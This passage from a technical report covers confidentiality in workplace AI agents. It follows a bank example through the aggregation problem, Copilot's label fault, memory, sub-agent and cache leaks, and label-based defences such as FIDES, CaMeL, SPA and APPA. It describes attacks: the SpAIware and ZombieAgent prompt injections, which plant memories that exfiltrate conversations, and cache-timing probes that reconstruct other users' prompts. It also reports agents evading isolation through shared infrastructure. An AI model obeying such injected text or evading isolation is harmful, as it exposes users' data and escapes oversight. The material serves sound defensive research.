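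The developers were allowed to view those screens and to create public repositories, so every permission check passed, as in Dana's case. The usual safeguards missed the pictures because about 93 per cent of the cases were under an employee's personal username, where a scan of the company's own GitHub account wouldn't find them, and because tools that search for leaked passwords scan text, not pictures.

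Glow's count shows that such leaks occur in ordinary work, but it doesn't give a rate, because nobody knows how many screenshots agents handled correctly over the same period. The case is also unusual because the agents lacked a proper way to attach pictures, which would have given them much less reason to publish them.

### Permitted facts that reveal a forbidden one

A reader can sometimes work out a secret from facts they are allowed to have. This is called the aggregation problem, and statisticians faced it long before AI agents existed.

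Suppose the bank lets Priya see the average salary of any team with at least five members, but never an individual's salary. A team of nine has an average of £60,000. One person joins, and the average rises to £62,000. The team's total pay was 9 × £60,000 = £540,000 and is now 10 × £62,000 = £620,000. If nobody else's pay changed, the new member earns the difference, £80,000. In general,

s = (n + 1)m₁ − n m₀

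- *s* is the new member's salary.
- *n* is the number of people in the team before the change.
- *m₀* and *m₁* are the average salaries before and after.

The minimum team size gives no protection here, because both teams are large enough. Rounding each average to the nearest £1,000 would help a little. Each average could then be off by up to £500 per person, or £4,500 in total for the first team of nine and £5,000 for the second team of ten. Priya's figure for the salary could therefore be off by up to £9,500, so she would know only that it lies between £70,500 and £89,500.

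Neither average is confidential, and a filter that searches the assistant's answers for individual salaries would find none. To prevent the disclosure, the software would need a record that Priya saw the earlier average, perhaps months ago in a document the assistant never handled. It would also have to check combinations of facts, whose number grows very quickly. Twenty facts need 20 entries in an access list, but they form 2²⁰ − 21 = 1,048,555 combinations of two or more.

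The same thing happens with text. Suppose the staff handbook says the bank pays for temporary cover only during medical leave, and the team's public rota shows temporary cover for the analyst from March. All four colleagues are allowed to read both documents. If Dana asks for a note on next month's staffing, the assistant could combine them and write that the analyst is going on medical leave, without having opened the HR note.

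This is a gap in Liu's rule from the previous section, which allows a source into the prompt only if everyone present may see it. The handbook and the rota both pass. Priya could have made the same inference without help, but would have had to find the two passages and think of connecting them. An assistant that searches everything and looks for connections does this routinely.

Statistical databases can partly prevent such disclosures by refusing certain combinations of queries or adding random noise to each answer. A small random error in an average salary does little harm, but there is no obvious way to add one to a sentence about someone's leave. The bank can identify a few dangerous combinations of data in advance and keep the data in each combination apart. For the rest, it depends on the judgement of the model or the person who reads the draft.

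### The Microsoft 365 Copilot fault of January 2026

Some disclosures without an attacker don't involve the model's judgement. Microsoft lets organisations mark emails and files with sensitivity labels such as "Confidential", and write data-loss-prevention rules that set how its software handles each label. One such rule stops Copilot from processing labelled items. In early 2026 the rule failed for some emails, and Copilot Chat summarised messages it should never have received.

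Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) describes how the rule normally works. Its author sent an email labeled Confidential about an invented "Project Bunny", then asked Copilot Chat about the project. Copilot replied that it had found an internal reference but couldn't disclose the contents because of the label.

Customers first reported the fault on 21 January. In its advisory of 3 February (CW1226324), Microsoft attributed it to a "code issue" that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Other folders were apparently unaffected. Microsoft was distributing a fix by 10 February and expected to finish by the 24th. TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* notes that the emails in those folders presumably included entire threads, with messages that other people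 had written.

Microsoft replied that the fault had not given anyone access to information they weren't already authorised to see. This is probably true, since Copilot answers with the permissions of the person who asks, and people are normally allowed to read their own drafts and sent mail. Nothing in either account suggests that one employee's confidential email appeared in another employee's answer.

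But an organisation that sets this rule has decided that certain material should not go to Copilot, whoever is asking. Under contextual integrity, the fault added a recipient and broke the terms on which the organisation had let Microsoft's software handle its email. The bank might have promised the client in the takeover that no AI system would process the deal papers. If Dana's sent messages about the deal then went into a prompt, the bank would have broken that promise even though only Dana saw the answer. The rule also protected against Dana pasting a Copilot summary into a message to Priya without realising that part of it came from a labelled email.

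The fault was in the software that fetches emails, not in the model. That software is supposed to check each email's label and withhold confidential emails before it builds the prompt. It didn't do this for two folders, so the model received the confidential text as ordinary material for an answer. Better training would not have prevented this, because even a model that followed its instructions perfectly would have produced the same summaries. The software violated complete mediation, Saltzer and Schroeder's principle that a system must check every access to every object.

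An error of this kind is much easier to deal with than a model's lapse of judgement because it has a definite cause, and programmers can correct it for every user at once. Administrators can also test for it easily by putting a labelled message in each mail folder and asking Copilot about all of them. Office365ITPros calls Sent Items an obvious folder to test, since confidential messages regularly end up there, and questions how Microsoft tests its software before release. Customers who relied on the rule had no protection in those two folders until the fix arrived. The advisory didn't establish whether the error was there from the start or came in with a later update.

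## Memory, sub-agents and shared caches

When a session ends, its context window disappears, but by then the agent may have saved or passed on much of its contents. The takeover file and the HR note can therefore affect a conversation months later, or one that doesn't include Dana. Data outlive their context in four main ways, and each one drops information that the original permission checks relied on.

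| Carrier | What it copies | What it drops | How the copy returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | Facts the agent or user chose to keep | The sources' access lists and authors | A search adds matching entries to a later prompt |
| Summary of a long conversation | The gist of earlier messages and tool results | The boundaries between messages, and their roles | The summary replaces the old messages in every later prompt |
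| Hand-off to a sub-agent | Instructions and background that the first agent writes | The document behind each fact, and who may learn it | The sub-agent uses the facts in its tool calls and its answer |
| Prompt cache | Numbers the model computed from a prompt | Who sent the prompt | A later prompt with the same opening gets a faster reply |

### One memory entry from two files

*MemLineage* (2026) describes a memory system in which an entry consists of some text, the time it was written and any metadata that the agent or its software attaches. The agent can create an entry without being asked. Later, the software searches for related entries and adds them to the prompt, as it does with documents. An entry has an access list only if the system's designers provided for one.

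Suppose Dana's assistant saves this sentence to memory: "The purchase closes in March, when the deal team will be an analyst short because of medical leave." Dana may read both the takeover file and the HR note it came from, but Lee may read only the file and Omar only the note, so neither source's access list is right for the new entry.

| Who may read the entry | What happens |
|---|---|
| Everyone on the takeover file's list | Lee learns about the medical leave |
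| Everyone on the HR note's list | Omar learns about the purchase |
| Everyone on either list | Both disclosures happen |
| Only people on both lists | Only Dana can read the entry |

The last rule is the safe one. Under it, only Dana can read the entry, since {Dana, Lee} ∩ {Dana, Omar} = {Dana}. *ClawMMU* (2026), a memory design for agents, applies the same principle to tasks and sessions, so an agent may use derived memory only where it may use all of the inputs. The rule can be stricter than necessary, since Lee could safely read the first half of the sentence. The assistant could save two separate entries, but would then lose the connection between the dates, which may be the part Dana needs.

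Now suppose Omar joins the deal team. Both lists then include Omar, so only Dana and Omar can safely read the entry. If the software copies those two names onto the entry and Omar leaves the team a month later, the document server will refuse Omar the takeover file, but the memory system will still supply the file's contents. To avoid this, the software should link the entry to its sources and check the sources' current access lists at every retrieval.

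*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of persistent agents, finds that an agent can keep a permission long after the consent behind it has lapsed, and that there is usually no mechanism to detect this. Only 72 of the 435 works it covers address authority. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes testing this by running three versions of the same history, in which a collaborator keeps access to a project, loses it, or loses and regains it. Once the collaborator loses access, the assistant's next handover should leave out the project details.

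### Deleting the source

If human resources deletes the note when the analyst returns, the memory entry still mentions the medical leave. The deletion could even give Lee access to the entry, because a deleted note has no access list and poorly written software might check only the takeover file's list.

To handle deletion, ClawMMU gives each piece of memory a counter that goes up when its owner revokes that memory. Anything derived from the memory records the counter's value at the time. If the HR note's counter stands at 3 when the assistant writes the entry, revoking the note raises the counter to 4, which no longer matches the value recorded with the entry, so the entry becomes invalid. The closing date in the entry is also lost, although nobody wanted to delete it, and the assistant would have to write a new entry from the takeover file alone.

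This works only if the entry lists every source that contributed to it. All four of Dana's sources were in the context window at the time, and the model's computation mixes them. The cautious choice is to list all four, but then revoking the conference email would also invalidate the entry.

Counters also can't reach a copy that Dana has pasted into a spreadsheet, and restoring a backup may bring the deleted note back. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* suggests testing every accessible derived copy with the same probing questions before deletion, after deletion and after a restoration. A bank with a legal duty to erase personal data would need such tests, because the original file can be gone while copies remain.

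### SpAIware, 2024

An attacker can also use memory to make a single prompt injection last. *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*, a post on the security blog Embrace The Red, demonstrates this on ChatGPT's Mac app.

1. The user asks ChatGPT to look at an untrusted website or document.
2. Instructions in that text get ChatGPT to call its memory tool and save an entry written by the attacker.
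3. ChatGPT includes the entry in every new conversation. The entry tells it to send the user's messages and its own replies to the attacker through an image's address, the method that EchoLeak later used. The image can be invisible.

After the user visits the website once, the attacker receives all later conversations. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* treats this as a failure to protect trusted storage, because ChatGPT presumably relies on its memories as a record of what the user wants, and a stranger's web page should not have been able to change them.

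The researcher had reported in May 2024 that websites could plant false memories, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security one. After a full demonstration in June, OpenAI fixed the Mac app in September, blocking the leak through images. According to Embrace The Red, a website or document could still write any content into memory, so an attacker could still influence later conversations.

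Two security companies later found similar weaknesses. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, ChatGPT saved instructions from a shared file to its memory, then carried out the attacker's task before answering each new question. Tenable's *HackedGPT* lists seven ChatGPT vulnerabilities and attack techniques, including some that persist and some that extract private information from users' saved memories.

### Summaries that change who seems to be speaking

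When a conversation grows too long, the agent's software can also replace the earlier part with a summary, a step called compaction. Dana's four tool results might become one paragraph, which would probably omit the line "deal team only" from the top of the takeover file. If the bank later wants to remove that file from the session, it can't simply delete a tool result, because the summary mixes the file's contents with everything else.

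Compaction can also hide where a request came from. If the stranger's email asks delegates to send in a list of colleagues, the summary might include "To do: send the organisers a list of colleagues." The email was a tool result, but this line reads like part of Dana's plan. The attention gates that Shilov and colleagues designed wouldn't help by default, because they label the model's own output as trusted.

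*SAFE-Mem* (2026) uses the term "authority laundering" for the equivalent problem in stored memory, where a memory gains authority that its source never had. Filters that look for suspicious wording work poorly against it. A false statement such as "the organisers' payment details have changed" contains no instruction, and an attacker can put paraphrases of it on several pages so that it appears to have independent support. *ClawMMU* instead assigns authority by origin. Tool results and web searches get the lowest level, which lets the model read them but never act on them, and anything the model writes from them stays at that level.

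### SPA: labels that last from one request to the next

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) applies this kind of control to a whole agent. For each request, a planner model writes a complete plan before any tool runs, using a small language with six kinds of step, including calling a tool, retrieving a stored result and displaying text. A checker rejects the plan if a tool call would break the rules on where data may go. Ordinary software then carries out the plan exactly as written. The planner never sees what the tools return, so an email that arrives during the task can't change the plan.

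Every piece of data has a confidentiality label *C* and an integrity label *I*, which records how far the system trusts it. Data may flow from a source *s* to a destination *d* only if

C(s) ≤ C(d) and I(d) ≤ I(s)

- *C(s)* is how confidential the data are, and *C(d)* is the most confidential material the destination may receive.
- *I(s)* is how trusted the data are, and *I(d)* is the least trust the destination accepts.

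Data derived from several sources carries the confidentiality restrictions of all of them and is no more trusted than the least trusted source. The levels don't have to be ranked in a single order, so the bank could define separate compartments for deals and personnel. A summary of the takeover file and the HR note would belong to both compartments, and the checker would reject a plan to post it in a channel that isn't cleared for either.

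SPA stores each result as contents, a label and a description. Later planners see only the description, which an earlier planner wrote before any tool ran. If a new plan uses the result, the software retrieves the contents together with their label. Instructions in a stored web page therefore can't reach a later planner, as they could in the SpAIware case.

To test this, Girrens and Wang split the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark into sequences of two to five requests. The table shows the share of tasks completed without an attack and the share of attacks that succeeded.

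| What later planners see | Flow checks | Tasks completed | Attacks succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored contents | Off | 65.9% | 0.6% |
| Descriptions only | Off | 62.5% | 0.3% |
| Descriptions only | On | 35.3% | 0.2% |

The results show SPA's drawbacks more clearly than its benefit. Hiding the stored contents caused few problems, but the flow checks stopped about 45 per cent of runs. Many legitimate tasks need outside data for an important action. To pay an invoice, for example, an agent has to take the account number from the invoice. Attacks rarely succeeded even when planners could read everything in storage, so, as Girrens and Wang acknowledge, the benchmark hardly tested the delayed attacks that SPA is meant to stop. The 0.2 per cent includes two runs that the benchmark counted as successful attacks although SPA had rejected the plan.

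The better argument for SPA is that its checks don't depend on how persuasive an attacker's text is, though they do require the bank to set the labels and tool policies correctly and the user's request to be trustworthy. If Dana pastes the stranger's email into a request, SPA treats the email as trusted. SPA's storage procedure also has no step that removes a result when someone deletes the source, so the bank would need something like ClawMMU's counters.

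### Handing work to a sub-agent

A sub-agent is another model run, with its own context window, that does part of a job for the first agent. Dana's assistant might ask one to arrange temporary cover, explaining that the deal team needs an analyst from March, when the purchase closes, because of medical leave. The sub-agent never opens the takeover file or the HR note, so neither server checks its permissions. Its context window contains no information about who may learn of the purchase or the medical leave, and it could mention both in a web search or an email to a recruitment agency.

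Giving the sub-agent a narrow access token would stop it from opening further files, but the sensitive facts are already in its instructions. The first agent could leave them out, but that again depends on the model's judgement. Otherwise, the software has to make the sub-agent inherit the restrictions on the data the first agent has read.

A similar problem arises when the sub-agent returns its answer. If it has read a hostile web page, it may repeat the page's claims as its own findings. SPA supports a limited form of safe hand-off, in which a plan can send untrusted text to a second model that has no tools and must answer in a fixed format. The answer keeps the combined labels of everything the second model read, so a summary of an untrusted email is also labelled untrusted.

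### What a shared cache reveals

Caches carry much less information, but they can carry it between people with no other connection. For each token in a prompt, the model computes numbers called keys and values, which it uses to process later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same text, the server can reuse the numbers for the shared opening. This is called prompt caching.

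According to Anthropic's developer guide *Prompt caching*, reusing a cached prompt doesn't affect the model's output, so the HR note can't appear in Priya's answer through the cache. But a faster reply can show that someone recently sent a prompt with the same opening. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) traces this leak to the identifiers such caches use to find a match, which are computed from the tokens alone and not linked to the sender.

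In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested 17 providers for prompt caching in September and October 2024. They sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters from one account and a prompt with the same first 95 per cent from another, then compared the second account's response times with those for completely new prompts. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. OpenAI was one of the seven, but only its model for converting text into embeddings shared a cache this widely, while its chat model shared one only within each customer organisation.

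An attacker could use the timings to check whether someone had sent a text that the attacker already had. Gu and colleagues could not recover unknown text in practice, partly because sending a guess caches it, so a repeated test would detect the attacker's own prompt. After they reported the problem to the providers, at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations.

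In laboratory tests, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *I Know What You Asked*, reconstructed other users' prompts one token at a time. They sent requests with several possible next tokens and watched which one the server handled first, because its software gives priority to requests with the longest cached opening. With no background knowledge, the attack succeeded 95 per cent of the time. In one case where they knew the prompt's template, they found a user's gender, age, weight and height with 60 requests. They ran these tests on a simulated service with a single graphics processor, so the results are weak evidence of how well the attack would work on a large commercial service.

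### Where a provider's separation stops

OpenAI now says that organisations don't share caches, and Anthropic has the same rule. Anthropic also separates caches by workspace within an organisation, but not on Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud. Microsoft's *Prompt caching* says that Azure subscriptions don't share caches either.

The bank probably counts as one organisation, so these rules would keep out other companies but might not separate Priya from Dana. The practical risk is small, because Priya would need to send prompts directly to the model and reproduce the exact opening of Dana's prompt, including any system message and all the text before the takeover file. The bank can reduce the risk further by giving each user a separate cache key, as OpenAI recommends to guard against this kind of probing. But it can't clear OpenAI's cache on request, so the numbers computed from a deleted note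 may remain for up to 24 hours.

A company that resells access to models can undo the provider's separation of customers' caches. In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested Groq, Fireworks and OpenAI in late 2025 and found that each kept its direct customers' caches separate. But OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, sent its customers' requests under shared credentials, so each provider treated them as a single customer. Through OpenRouter, one account could detect another's prompts at all three providers, although at OpenAI only 4.8 per cent of requests showed this. The caches were separate again when customers supplied their own provider credentials.

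*KeyPooling* (Sun, Cai et al., 2026) found the same weakness in five open-source gateways connected to OpenAI and Anthropic. When customers shared a credential, all five let one customer detect another's cached text. Tests on one commercial route also recovered eight consecutive pieces of a planted test secret, which shows that an attacker can sometimes extract text as well as confirm a guess. Careless settings aren't the only cause in large gateways, because Anthropic allows 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with more customers than that has to put some in the same workspace or separate them in another way.

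Providers cannot hide hits in a shared cache by delaying the fast replies, as Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go*. When the server skips the cached part of one request, it starts the requests waiting behind it sooner. On an otherwise idle server, reusing 1,024 tokens made all 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore send a guess followed by other requests, and time those to learn whether the guess was in the cache.

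They measure the attacker's success as

advantage = P("cached" | cached) − P("cached" | not cached)

The attack's score is the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is in the cache, minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. Random guessing scores 0 and perfect detection scores 1. With realistic traffic at up to half of one server's capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Sun and Xiao also prove that any speed-up a customer can observe from other customers' text reveals some information about that text. They recommend a separate cache for each group of users who trust one another.

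The overhead of separate caches depends on how much text the groups have in common. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) found that giving every user a separate cache delayed the first token by 2.3 to 8.9 per cent on a 13-billion-parameter model and by 8.3 to 38.9 per cent on a 70-billion-parameter one. Sharing the cache for the public opening of each prompt, such as standard instructions and tool descriptions, and separating everything after it reduces this overhead. Sun, Cai and colleagues estimate that this arrangement would raise costs by 1.7 to 2.5 per cent.

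### Separate contexts on shared infrastructure

The bank might use one agent for deals and another for personnel, each with its own context window. This prevents the two files from mixing inside the model unless the agents share a folder, memory store or login. Anything one agent can change and the other can observe is a possible route between them. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with each other. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes these agents as bypassing their isolation through shared infrastructure.

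The bank therefore has to separate the storage, credentials and cache keys as well as the context windows. If both agents save their notes to a memory store under Dana's account, Dana's next question about March could bring the closing date and the medical leave back into one prompt.

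## Enforcing boundaries in software around the model

Separate agents for deals and personnel keep the two files apart only until someone needs both. Dana has to know about both the purchase and the leave to arrange cover for the March closing. The bank then needs software that tracks which restrictions apply to everything the assistant writes and refuses to send text to people who may not read it. Information-flow control does this by attaching labels to data and combining the labels whenever the data are combined.

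### Labels and joins

The standard theory comes from Dorothy Denning's *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976). Every piece of data has a label, and an ordering of the labels determines where the data may go. Any two labels have a join, which is the least restrictive label that preserves the restrictions of both. Software can therefore label a document compiled from two files by joining the files' labels, without understanding their contents.

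FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft in 2025, applies this to agents. In the version that suits the bank best, a label is a pair (*S*, *t*), and the join is

(S₁, t₁) ⊔ (S₂, t₂) = (S₁ ∩ S₂, t)

- *S* is the set of people who may read the data. Only people in both sets may read the combination.
- *t* is either "trusted" or "untrusted". The combination is trusted only if both parts are.

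Each tool result has a label, and the software combines it with the context window's label. The table shows these labels as Dana's assistant reads its four sources. In this example, the bank trusts anything its staff wrote.

| Source | Its label | Context label after reading it |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover file | {Dana, Lee}, trusted | {Dana, Lee}, trusted |
| HR note | {Dana, Omar}, trusted | {Dana}, trusted |
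| Staff handbook | {Dana, Lee, Omar, Priya}, trusted | {Dana}, trusted |
| Conference email | Anyone, untrusted | {Dana}, untrusted |

Before every tool call, ordinary software outside the model compares the labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic rules. A trust rule permits an action with consequences only if the context that produced it is trusted. A reader rule permits a message only if

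R ⊆ S

where *R* is everyone who can see the destination and *S* is the set of people who may read the message. The channel has four members and *S* contains only Dana, so the software blocks the post. The trust rule would block it too, because of the stranger's email.

The bank would have to insist on the reader rule. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy under which a tool that sends data out must satisfy only one of the two rules. The reasoning is that a release from a trusted context is presumably intentional. But if the assistant skipped the stranger's email, its context would be trusted, and this policy would let it tell Priya about the medical leave. The policy is designed to stop attackers, so it doesn't prevent the assistant from oversharing when no attacker is involved.

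### Label creep

Suppose the post contains only the handbook's holiday rules, which Priya is allowed to read. The software still blocks it because the context label is {Dana}, and nothing the assistant reads later can widen that label. This is called label creep, and after a busy morning it might leave the assistant unable to write to anyone but Dana.

The software can't safely make an exception for the handbook. The model computes each token from the whole prompt, so any source may have affected any word, and tracing the words to the handbook wouldn't rule out influence from other sources. If the assistant quoted the handbook's section on sick pay because it had just read the HR note, a reader might infer the leave from the choice of section. FIDES therefore labels every model response with the join of all the labels in the prompt.

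Costa and colleagues describe a method that identifies which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. If the bank regenerated the post from the handbook, the HR note would not be in the model's context. The handbook's label would then be nearly right, because only the choice of which messages to keep would still depend on the full context. *GIF* (2026) instead estimates how much information flows between individual tokens and has a language model decide whether to allow the action. That could permit many more harmless posts, but the boundary would again depend on an estimate and a model's judgement.

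### One context for each purpose

A simpler remedy is to keep data with different labels in separate contexts. The bank could run one context for deals, one for personnel and one for general matters, much as the Chinese Wall rule in finance keeps an adviser to one client from seeing a competitor's files. The general context would contain only the handbook and the conference email, so its summary could go to the channel.

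Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, simulated how much this helps. They generated random tasks, most with 20 tool calls, and divided the calls among several agents that each kept a running label. They measured lost usefulness as the share of calls that introduced sensitive data or ran in a context already marked sensitive, since a policy might block those calls.

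Splitting the work among more agents and giving the sensitive tools to a few dedicated agents each reduced the loss. When all messages went through a central coordinator, the coordinator picked up every label they carried. With four sensitive calls and five working agents, this increased the loss by about 5 percentage points compared with letting agents contact each other directly.

However, direct contact between agents creates more connections to monitor. If every agent can contact every other, *n* agents have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, so 5 agents have 10 links and 20 agents have 190. Even the best layout lost some usefulness because some tasks need sensitive data. The simulation used no language models and counted every call in a sensitive context as a loss, so it is better evidence of which layouts spread labels than of how many office tasks would fail.

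Clearing the context between tasks also removes its labels. Christodorescu and colleagues call this secure but point out that the agent loses what it has learned. If Dana follows up with "now tell Lee about the cover", the assistant would have to start again.

### Limiting what hostile text can do

A simple rule corresponds to the trust half of the label. David C credits it to a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. After reading the conference email, Dana's assistant could do only what the stranger could do at the bank, which is little more than send Dana another email. If the assistant reads text by several people, a safe interpretation of the rule is that it keeps only the privileges they all share.

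This rule depends on who wrote the text, so it doesn't protect secrets. The HR employee who wrote the note may well be allowed to post in the team channel, in which case the assistant could still post there after reading it.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from a similar principle. Once an agent has read untrusted text, it should be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that limit the agent to certain kinds of task.

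| Design | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its tool calls before any tool returns data | Change the contents of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model run reads each document and returns, say, yes or no | Cause a wrong answer about its own document |
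| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | Falsify the values that the reading model extracts |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program, which software then runs on the data | Change the contents that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | The software removes the user's prompt after turning it into a query | Affect the query, but not how the model words the answer |

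Willison proposed the Dual LLM pattern in 2023. Suppose Dana asks the assistant to accept the conference invitation. The planning model receives Dana's request but not the email. It uses the reading model to find the reply address, and ordinary software stores the answer in a variable, $ADDRESS. The planning model writes a call that sends the acceptance to $ADDRESS, and the software fills in the stored address when it runs the call. The stranger can supply a misleading address but can't add a step that opens the takeover file.

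*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) takes this approach further with CaMeL, in which the planning model writes a whole program. An interpreter runs the program, tracks a label for every value and checks a policy before each tool call. SPA, the system with labels that persist between requests, has a similar design.

The bank needs the labels. Without them, the plan "open the HR note, summarise it, post the summary in the channel" could count as safe in the Dual LLM sense because no hostile text had affected it, but Priya would still learn about the leave.

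### A post the bank can send

FIDES combines labels with the Dual LLM pattern, but hides a tool result from the planner only if showing it would make the planner's context more restricted. It can handle Dana's request as follows.

1. The planner's context contains only Dana's request, which FIDES treats as public and trusted. The planner asks for the four sources. Each would add a restriction, so the software stores them in variables and shows the planner only the variables' names.
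2. The planner asks a second model, with no tools, to summarise the handbook and the email. The software stores the summary in a new variable with the label {Dana, Lee, Omar, Priya}, untrusted.
3. The planner calls the posting tool and passes the name of that variable.
4. The software checks the call. The decision to post and the choice of channel came from a trusted context, and everyone in the channel may read the summary. The software fills in the text and posts it.

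The planner can order other summaries from the same variables.

| Sources in the summary | Who may read it | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Handbook, email | Dana, Lee, Omar, Priya | The team channel |
| Takeover file, handbook, email | Dana, Lee | A private message to Lee |
| HR note, handbook, email | Dana, Omar | A private message to Omar |
| All four | Dana | Dana's own chat |

The first model never reads the secrets, and the model that writes the channel summary receives only the handbook and the email. Priya's post therefore can't contain the leave or the closing date, however badly either model behaves. The bank can show Priya the short check in ordinary software that guarantees this.

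The arrangement has some practical weaknesses. The variable names must be neutral, since a file name such as "Medical leave, March" would reveal what the variable hides. The planner also needs access to the labels, or it may summarise all four sources and be unable to post the result. And the stranger can still put a false claim or a harmful link into the summary, because this policy allows untrusted text in the body of a message. The bank could remove links, or require a person to read any post based on outside text.

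The bank would be using a FIDES mechanism in a configuration that Costa and colleagues didn't test. Their experiments hid data only when it was untrusted, never because it was confidential, so the HR note would have gone straight into the planner's context.

### How much a short answer can reveal

Hiding everything makes some tasks impossible, because the planner may need to know what an email asks for before it can choose the next step. FIDES can have the second model answer in a fixed format, such as yes or no, and then show the planner that answer. A choice among *N* options carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information, so *k* answers carry at most

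k log₂ N

One choice among 16 options carries at most 4 bits, so 20 such answers carry at most 80. Four answers are enough to reveal a four-digit PIN, which takes about 13.3 bits, and 20 are enough to spell out any string of 17 lower-case letters. The bank would therefore need to limit the total bits across a whole task, since a limit on each answer does little if the planner can keep sending queries.

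Limiting the assistant to a short answer protects integrity fairly well. If an email can only make the assistant choose between "meeting request" and "no meeting request", the answer has no room for new instructions. The email can still cause the wrong choice, so the options need to be harmless.

Even a one-bit answer may breach confidentiality. A yes or no to "Is the analyst on medical leave?" reveals the whole secret. Capping the number of bits limits how much someone can learn, but HR still has to decide whether the answer to a particular question may leave the HR note's boundary.

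### Reading in a forked context

*APPA* (Kravchenko, Liventsev et al., 2026) uses temporary copies of the context. Before the agent reads a restricted source, the software forks the agent's context into a child, which starts with the parent's history and label. The child reads the source and returns an answer in a format that the parent fixed beforehand. The format allows values such as bounded numbers and choices from a list, but no free text. The software then discards the child's context, and the parent can continue without having read the source.

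In one example, a support agent needs details from a public web page that anyone could have written. A child agent reads the page and returns a ticket number, a severity and the name of a component. Any instructions on the page stay in the child agent's context.

The child has to inherit the parent's label because it inherits the parent's history. If a parent that had read the takeover file could create a child with a clean label, the child could send out the file's contents. Forking therefore helps only if it happens before the assistant reads the restricted source. Discarding the child also doesn't undo its actions in the outside world, such as sending an email.

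At the bank, a child could read the HR note and return only the number of analysts available in March. An answer of four instead of five reveals that someone will be away but not why. Kravchenko and colleagues stress that checking the format doesn't make such an answer public. Unless the bank has specified in advance who may read the answer and whether to trust it, the answer keeps the child's restrictions.

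Before running a call, APPA also checks the label the call would produce. This matters when one tool both reads and sends data, such as a tool that collects a confidential ledger and emails it in a single step. A check of the context beforehand would find nothing confidential, and a check afterward would be too late to stop the email.

### Who may release a secret

Some tasks require sharing information with people the labels exclude. For example, Dana may want to tell Lee that the team needs cover, but Lee isn't on the HR note's list of permitted readers. Declassification is an authorised decision to release data, or something derived from them, to readers the label excludes. The equivalent for trust is endorsement, which lets the software treat a piece of untrusted text as trusted for a defined purpose.

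The bank has to decide who can authorise a release. Dana is allowed to read the HR note but may not have the right to share it, so the request might have to go to HR. Each approval should cover only a specific message and recipient. If HR approves sending Lee "the team needs cover from 3 March", the assistant should not be able to use that approval to send a longer message or to send it to someone else.

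*Agent libOS* (2026) ties each approval to one exact message, one recipient and the current versions of the sources, and the agent can use it only once. APPA similarly approves a single call in its final wording and leaves the context's label unchanged. The next message based on the HR note needs a new approval.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) limits each release of untrusted data to one field of one action. For example, a programming agent may edit the file at a path given in an error log, but the log's contents can't also determine which tool the agent uses or whether the change is marked as approved. In 400 test runs on code repositories, no unauthorised action got past the checks, and the agent safely completed 231 tasks (58 per cent).

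### Results from 2025

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark, mostly with GPT-4o. The table shows how many attacks succeeded, after the researchers removed cases the benchmark had misjudged, and the share of tasks completed without an attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy | 152 | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
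| Basic agent with labels and policy | 0 | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES with policy | 0 | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

On average across the four areas, the basic agent completed 84 per cent of tasks without a policy and 42 per cent with one. By hiding data, FIDES recovered only some of this loss, completing 50 per cent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, its lead over the basic agent grew from 8 to 16 percentage points.

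Although the attacks were fixed, the zeros are stronger evidence here than they would be for a trained defence, because a more persuasive email wouldn't have changed its own label. The result does depend on the labels being right. The researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the labels covered every route the attacks would take, but a bank wouldn't have a list of those routes.

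Very few attacks succeeded in CaMeL's 2025 evaluation, too. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) reports two. In one, the user had told the agent to pay whatever a document said, and the attacker had changed the document. Labels can't prevent a fraudulent payment like this if the user has asked the agent to obey the document. In the other, the agent quoted a hostile hotel review word for word, which the benchmark counted as a successful attack.

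### Results from 2026

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two newer models. With its policy checks on, CaMeL blocked every attack in the runs that finished, but it completed only 18 of 48 task runs (37.5 per cent) with each model, about half as many as with the checks off.

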